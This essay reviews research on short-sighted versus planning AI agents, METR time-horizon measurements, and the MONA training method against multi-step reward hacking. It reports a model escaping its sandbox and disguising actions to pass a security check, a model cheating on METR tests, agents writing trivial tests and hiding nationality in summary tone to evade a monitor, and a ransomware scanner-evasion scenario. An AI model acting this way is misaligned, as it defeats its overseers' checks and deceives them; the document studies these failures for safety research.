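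He accepts several reasons for pessimism. The most important tasks may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may not be able to control which goals an AI ends up with. A powerful short-sighted agent might be easy to convert into a long-sighted one, and training for long-term goals directly might work better. He also expects many people to want AI systems that pursue goals such as a company's profits over the coming year.

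Carlsmith thinks AI safety research often doesn't require models with long-term goals. Models could write papers under supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs in a codebase or test its security, while the people in charge thought about the long-term direction of the work.

Whether this is possible depends partly on how well long tasks divide into short ones. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation organisation METR tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. It does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

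Nobody could divide up the debugging in the same way, but it might still suit Carlsmith's arrangement, in which steps happen in order and each can pass notes to the next. That arrangement would fail if the right repair looked like a mistake when it was made. For example, an engineer may have to remove a working patch before she can find the fault underneath, and a supervisor who rewards only visible improvement would stop her.

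Short tasks can also require concern for the distant future. Carlsmith points out that developers who train a chatbot to be harmless want it to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A non-planning agent can do this by following a stored rule against helping with bombs, but it will miss a slow-acting harm that no rule covers.

### What planning added in two games

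Paglieri and colleagues measured how planning affects performance in Crafter, a survival game in which players earn reward by unlocking 22 achievements. They first used Llama 3.3 70B, a large Meta model, without further training, and varied how often their instructions told it to write a plan.

They then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 games that the large model had played while making a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. One copy of the small model learned from the plans and the actions, and another learned from the same actions with every plan deleted. The researchers then trained both copies further by reinforcement learning. They also tried reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the average reward.

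| Model and training | Never plans | Plans some of the time | Plans at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no further training | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.349 |
| Small model, examples only | 0.286 | 0.343 | not reported |
| Small model, reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 | not reported |
| Small model, examples and then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 | not reported |

In the top row, "some of the time" means every four steps. The trained models decided for themselves when to plan.

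After the full training, the planning agent scored 30% more than the one that never planned. An agent trained to copy only the large model's actions also played worse than one trained to copy both its actions and its plans, so the plans contained useful information that the agent did not learn from the actions alone.

Planning too often can also make an agent perform worse. The large model lost most of its gain when it planned at every step instead of every four steps, even though it wrote more than three times as much text. Paglieri and colleagues think that frequent replanning makes an agent unstable, because each new plan can contradict the one before.

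Their other game, partially observable graph search, supports this. An agent moves through a network of points towards a target and can see only the connections nearby. The agent that planned at every step returned most often to the point it had just left, and it reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. Agents that never planned also doubled back a lot.

The bottom half of the table shows that planning can also hurt. Without examples to learn from, the small model planned so badly that it did worse than when it didn't plan, and it wrote about twenty times as much. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at graph search when it planned never or almost never, perhaps because the game was too easy for it to need plans.

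These results probably understate how much less useful agents are when they don't plan. The "non-planning" agents wrote no plans, but they could still have looked ahead internally. Their reinforcement learning also used a discount factor of 1, so it could teach them habits that led to rewards much later. And Crafter rewards many of the stages on the way to its final achievement, so an agent can get rewards without looking far ahead. A truly myopic agent should do much worse in a game that gives rewards only at the end.

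Paglieri and colleagues also found that when they slightly penalized agents for every token of a plan, the agents planned less often and more briefly, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the agents had absorbed the planning into their weights, but still consider written plans indispensable for people to guide such agents.

### A week of work at a time

Outside games, the best-known measure of how well AI models do long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Despite the name, the time horizon doesn't measure how many future steps an agent takes into account when it makes a choice,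 or how long a model can run unattended.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR later put GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so it did not have an even chance at every task of that length.

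In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes a November update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Both accounts are second-hand, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the title of METR's own post that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

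Cheating can make an agent's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

Even a perfect measurement of time horizons wouldn't show how much of the work depends on planning, because METR doesn't compare each model with a version that can't look ahead. The original paper attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A programmer can debug for hours by reacting sensibly to one error message after another, and some of METR's tasks may depend more on this than on foresight. Still, a model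 that could do only what its present input fully specified would be unlikely to complete a week of work in which each result changes what to do next.

The models' remaining weaknesses also bear on what short-sighted agents cannot do. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The difficulty is partly the credit assignment problem. Even training that counts later rewards can't use a reward that arrives years afterwards, or one that nobody knows how to score.

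In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the tasks AI can handle in real research. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models, he finds that the work there is messier than METR's tasks and that AI completes much shorter tasks than the chart suggests. METR itself cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that models do worse on messy ones. If Naam is right, far-sighted systems can't yet do as much long work as the chart suggests, so developers may for now lose less by using short-sighted ones.

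### Persistence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and tested internally. The model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It also made a marked improvement in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and several later record-breaking entries cited its method.

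The same model caused problems that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI had told it to report its contest result only on an internal channel, but the contest's instructions were to post results publicly. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then posted the result. In another case, the model tried to see other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security check blocked it, it disguised what it was doing to get past the check.

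In both cases the model was trying to finish its current task and did not need to care about what happened afterwards. An agent that gives full weight to rewards within an episode and ignores everything after it could have done the same. This model stood out because it kept looking for another way when the obvious one was blocked. Such persistence is valuable in mathematics, where most attempts at a hard problem fail, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is a safeguard.

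OpenAI also found that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

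OpenAI then restored limited access, and on July 20 it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks since. This is some evidence that developers can curb the bad effects of persistence without going back to models that give up, though the trial was short and OpenAI was assessing its own model. The safeguards also sometimes interrupted the model for no good reason. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still trying to reduce these interruptions.

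## Letting an overseer do the looking ahead

A developer can give long jobs to an agent that does not pursue distant rewards if an overseer looks ahead for it. The agent learns one step at a time, and the overseer, either a person or another program, judges where each step is likely to lead.

Paul Christiano proposed a design of this kind in 2014 and called it an approval-directed agent. Such an agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate most highly, regardless of what happens afterwards. If misleading a customer would win a sale, an agent pursuing sales has a reason to do it, but an approval-directed agent has a reason only if it expects the overseer to approve.

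Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a testable training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". David Lindner, one of the researchers, said in a 2025 interview with Filan, an AI safety podcast host, that the underlying ideas were old but had gone by many names. "Process supervision", for example, once meant something very close to MONA. It now usually means rewarding each step while training the agent to maximize the sum of the rewards, so the agent can still gain by giving up a little reward on one step to get more on a later one.

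### Which influence the method removes

The table shows what each kind of training maximizes when an agent takes action a in situation s.

| Training | Quantity that the agent learns to maximize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(s,a) + the expected value of γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … |
| MONA | r(s,a) + A(s,a) |

In both rows, r(s,a) is the immediate reward, and r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards the agent receives later. A(s,a) is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

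In the six-step job, starting work brings −1 immediately and a total of 16 over the remaining steps. With γ at 1, starting is worth −1 + 16 = 15 under ordinary training. If the overseer forecasts the rest of the job correctly, A is also 16, so starting is worth 15 under MONA too, and the agent starts work. If the overseer expected a final payment of only 5, A would be 1. Starting would then be worth −1 + 1 = 0, and the agent would take the +1 for stopping.

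The two sixteens have different sources. In ordinary training, the 16 comes from rewards the agent actually collected. If the agent finds a way to corrupt the payment system so that the last step pays 100, the extra 80 raises the value of every earlier step that helped. Under MONA, the extra 80 affects only the last step, and the earlier steps get no credit for it unless the overseer foresaw it and approved.

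To train a neural network this way, the researchers record a whole run, cut it into one-step episodes, add the approval scores and update the network as usual. They define an agent as having an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and the thing can affect its score. They prove that an ordinary agent has such an incentive for every later situation and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has one only for the present situation, the present reward and the approval. A MONA agent can therefore still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

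Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as one that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, such as blocking a sensor and then exploiting the blocked sensor. MONA removes the reward for the first step unless the overseer likes that step, so the overseer does not need to recognize the hack.

### Softball tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

The researchers built three environments in which they expected ordinary training to produce such tricks. In the two that used language models, both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary training passed credit from the second step back to the first.

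In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but had no instructions to check whether they covered the problem. The program's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

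After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing very easy tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. It later settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent kept writing real solutions. Its measured reward was lower, but it did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. This held across ten runs of each method.

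Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write easy tests too, since an easy test can be correct and so earn full marks on the first step. Lindner replied that nothing in MONA pushes the agent towards easy tests, and that the scoring model probably slightly favoured thorough ones. The researchers hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. The good result may therefore depend partly on an overseer that favours thorough tests over ten identical ones, though the same overseer did not prevent the hack under ordinary training.

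The second environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. Gemini summarized an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's finances predicted that decision 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

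The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, and the agent praised her low debts and stable job. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the agent warned that she had very little disposable income. Switching nationalities across the test data greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made no difference.

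The researchers suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally reversed the monitor's score so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still used tone.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box in the hole. The agent can get more reward by pushing a box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

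The researchers based the approval on how well a separate agent, trained to push in one box and stop, could do from each position. Pushing a box in front of the camera did not help that agent, so the move received no special approval. An agent trained one step at a time with this approval put in a single box, whereas agents trained over longer horizons learned to block the camera.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculates exact rates for the neural-network version from data that Farquhar's team released. After ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

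| Environment | What ordinary training produced | What MONA produced | Effect of MONA on measured reward | Effect on the intended task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Trivial tests and programs that passed them | Varied tests and working programs | Lower | Better on separate tests |
| Loans | Summaries that hinted at nationality | Decisions without nationality | Down to about 0.4 | As good as possible without nationality |
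| Camera | Blocked camera and two boxes | One box | About 1 instead of 2, before the cost of moves | 99.9% as intended, up from 7.7% |

In all three cases, the reward that agents lost under MONA came from the trick. The researchers chose environments where the trick and the intended task conflict, so these results cannot show how much reward agents would lose under MONA on a task where the best far-sighted strategy is also honest. They also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary agents to learn to collude over prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

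MONA can also remove the trick from an agent that has already learned it. In a further experiment, the researchers used MONA to train a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the right behavior.

### How good the forecast has to be

With a perfect overseer, MONA can find the best policy, as the conversion between reward and approval implies. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a more useful result, which holds even if the expert is mediocre. If the approval is the reward the expert would collect by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it compares all its possible actions at each step, including ones the expert would not have tried, whereas an imitator only repeats the expert's choice.

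Real overseers also make mistakes in their forecasts. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers imitated this by adding random noise to the approval. With very noisy approval, an agent trained one step at a time often failed to deliver a box at all. Training it to count the rewards of several steps before relying on the approval fixed this, because the agent could then make up for some of the overseer's mistakes. When the horizon was too long, the agent started blocking the camera. At horizons in between, which Lindner put at roughly five to fifteen steps, it delivered a box without blocking the camera. He told Filan that he had expected noise to do more damage.

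This longer-horizon version resembles Holtman's planner that stops at N steps, with the overseer's estimate covering everything after the last step. But a longer horizon does not always help. Suppose one path brings rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another brings −1, +10 and −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that counts two steps compares totals of −9 and +9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Because of examples like this, the researchers could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of hacks, since an agent could always take the first step of a hack by luck.

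Random noise is also a mild kind of error, because it raises some scores and lowers others, while a person with a mistaken belief misjudges the same kind of action every time. Lindner accepted that such systematic errors could be worse, particularly if they favored the first step of a hack. He thought this unlikely, because the first steps tend to look strange to anyone judging progress on the task.

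Heath, an independent researcher, tried to replace the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with one that had to learn. He trained two classifiers on sample moves, one to predict whether the agent would end up behaving as intended and the other to predict whether it would hack. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

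The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its training runs were very short. The best one lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The failures also make the encouraging result on cheating less convincing, because an agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has had little opportunity to cheat. Heath's overseer had also seen examples of the hack labelled as such, so the experiment doesn't test MONA's main promise of preventing tricks that the overseer cannot recognize.

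### Ngo and Shah on whether approval is worth it

Five years before these experiments, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah argued about training on approval. Ngo thought it made training much harder without a clear gain in safety. Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, thought it did improve safety.

Ngo's first objection was that approval throws away information. In the email example, ordinary training can use the reply to score the email, but an overseer who must score it before the reply arrives can only guess how well it will work. If the overseer wrongly believes that formal emails work best, the agent will learn to write formal emails, and cold replies won't correct it. Similarly, it is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience react.

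The handicap grows as the task gets harder. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to develop if people had needed to understand the merits of its moves before training it.

Ngo's second complaint was that good approval has the same faults as reward. A far-sighted agent that gets a reward for every berry it collects has a reason to acquire land, tools and influence, because these bring more berries. An overseer who approves of any action they expect to lead to more berries will, if they forecast well, approve of acquiring these things too. The overseer could refuse to approve of land grabs, but a trainer using reward could also penalize any land grabs they noticed. Ngo argued that approval that never encourages such behavior would be easy to specify but would not teach the agent anything difficult.

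Shah granted that approval would be a real handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. But he thought that when they can't, small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best option, while small errors in approval rarely do. His example was a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

An example with invented numbers shows why this might be so. Suppose finishing the race earns 50, and a flaw in the scoring gives 0.1 for each step spent circling. Circling for 1,000 steps earns 100, so a far-sighted agent circles. Now suppose an overseer gives a myopic agent 1 for steering towards the finish and mistakenly gives 0.1 instead of 0 for circling. The agent heads for the finish because it compares only the rewards for the current step, so the error can't add up over time and change its choice.

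Ngo replied that the size of an error depends on where it enters. If the overseer has one false belief, for example that circling is a clever way to win, every act of circling gets a high score. Another participant doubted that approval would lead to anything as elaborate as a bid for power, because many separate judgments would all have to favor it. Ngo answered that the judgments are not separate, since the overseer asks the same question each time about where the action leads.

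Shah also argued that somebody has to do the forecasting, because nobody can wait a hundred years to find out whether an action was good. If the agent forecasts, people have to trust it to choose by their idea of a good outcome, and Shah knew of no good way to ensure that. If a person forecasts, perhaps with the agent's help, people know whose standards apply. Ngo agreed that plans lasting decades would need some forecasting, but he saw no reason to ignore the many results that become clear within minutes or weeks.

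By the end, the two had narrowed their disagreement to whether people can give useful approval without estimating outcomes. Shah thought they often do. Most people, for example, don't add up the consequences before rejecting a proposal to kill one patient and give his organs to five others. He also expected that the overseer could stay more capable than the agent, for instance by having two AI systems debate each other's proposals. He did not expect approval to do much better than ordinary reward if the agent were more capable than the overseer.

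### Waiting for the reply

An obvious compromise is semi-myopia, in which the overseer waits for the reply before scoring the agent's decision to send the message. Shah initially proposed this in response to the complaint about wasted information.

Ngo thought that letting the overseer wait for the outcome before scoring would recover some of the lost performance but lose the safety benefit. If a series of actions gradually misleads the overseer until the final situation looks wonderful, an overseer who scores at the end will give all those actions high marks. The agent then learns the same manipulation that ordinary training would have taught it, because the overseer has credited the earlier actions with the final outcome.

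Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to this in the loans environment. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model, which could not learn, read it and made the decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later step, but it soon learned to use a tone that swayed the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

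They arrange the ways of producing approval on a scale, starting with the safest.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this action | They have to be able to finish it, which restricts the agent most |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The agent learns only actions whose point they can see |
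| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | The agent may nudge them into completing a hack without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and scores the result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

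Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. Its drawback in the email example is that the overseer has to score the email without seeing the reply, even though the reply will arrive within the hour.

### What the experiments add to the argument

The frozen-model result supports Ngo's warning about semi-myopia. The main comparisons support Shah, because agents that received identical scores behaved differently depending on whether credit could pass from one step to the next. Ngo had shown that a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one can share the same best policy, but only if the immediate scores reflect all the later rewards. The scores for tests and summaries did not, because they came from a crude judge that could predict little about the second step. The crudeness helped, since a judge that foresaw how much easy tests would raise the final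 score might have rewarded them.

The results are less informative about Ngo's main worry, that an overseer may be fooled while imagining how a plan will turn out, as in his example of the propaganda novel. Lindner told Filan that the argument is correct in principle and that a policy that fools the overseer could score best even under MONA, but he doubted that training would find one. Training improves an agent by small changes, and each change has to raise the approval the agent gets now, so an agent that isn't already scheming has no easy path to a long scheme.

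Filan answered with a deliberately far-fetched case. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees giving a high score and so approves of it today. Each small change towards a stronger chemical would then earn a little more approval. Lindner had no argument against this and said the question was how often such things would occur. They agreed that an overseer is vulnerable when they correctly predict the high score but miss the bad way it comes about. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score won't reward the first step, and one who understands how the score comes about will reject it.

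None of the three environments tests this or includes an agent much more capable than its overseer, which is the situation MONA is meant for.

### What developers give up

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming environment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that simply listed the expected answer to each test, which takes only one step. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to spot because an agent can do less in one step than in ten. The size of a step therefore matters, and Lindner advised using the largest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic harm. An agent on a research task might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, whereas ordinary training would let it work all day and judge the result. A more capable agent can do more damage in an hour, so the safe step may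 shrink as systems improve.

The agent also can't learn a plan whose merit nobody can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee Sedol and the commentators did not dismiss the move when they saw it, and many strange openings that computers have discovered make sense to strong players after ten moves of analysis. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA agents to become considerably better than people at some work, because it is easier to recognize a good idea than to have one. He said he often reads a student's research proposal and finds it excellent, though he would never have thought of it himself.

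Google DeepMind's researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They wrote that it will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training, and that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They made an exception where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody fully trusts the monitor. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If ordinary training includes the scanner's alarms, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent has no reason to learn to compress the code, because doing so does not look like progress to the overseer.

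One critic replied that even the AI systems laboratories will use to speed up safety research are unlikely to have long-term hacks that nobody can see. If that is right, laboratories have little reason to accept weaker performance to prevent such hacks. The people who most need MONA would also have trouble knowing that they need it, since the problem it solves is by definition hard to notice.

Developers already train chatbots in a similar way. In the usual method of training on human feedback, people rate single replies and the model learns to get higher ratings, with no credit for what happens later in the conversation. Lindner described this as more or less MONA already. The choice is harder for agents that work through many steps, because developers could instead reward them for finishing the task. Approval for every step is also expensive to produce. Lindner thought this expense would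 probably outweigh any saving from simpler training, although MONA agents sometimes learned from fewer examples because they found good first steps sooner.

### Whether the pair is a planner

During training, the agent tries out actions, the overseer predicts where they lead, and the training algorithm strengthens the actions with the best scores. Under the narrow definition of planning, the agent and overseer together are a planner, even if neither would be one alone. They also pass the test of reaching distant results, as the six-step job shows.

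Once the agent is in use, the overseer may no longer be there, so the agent relies on forecasts the overseer made earlier. If the final payment for the job drops, the agent may keep starting the job anyway, as the plain imitator did, until the overseer scores new examples and someone retrains it.

MONA only removes the reward for plans that the overseer can't follow. It doesn't stop the agent from learning to plan to predict the overseer's approval, or from starting with long-term goals from earlier training.

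The set-up determines how much of the foresight comes from the agent and how much from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, though they warn that this makes single-step hacks more likely. An overseer who relies on such explanations is partly approving the agent's forecast. They also allow another AI model to act as the overseer. A machine is then looking ahead again, and the developer has to ask the same questions about the overseer that short-sighted training was supposed to make unnecessary for the agent.
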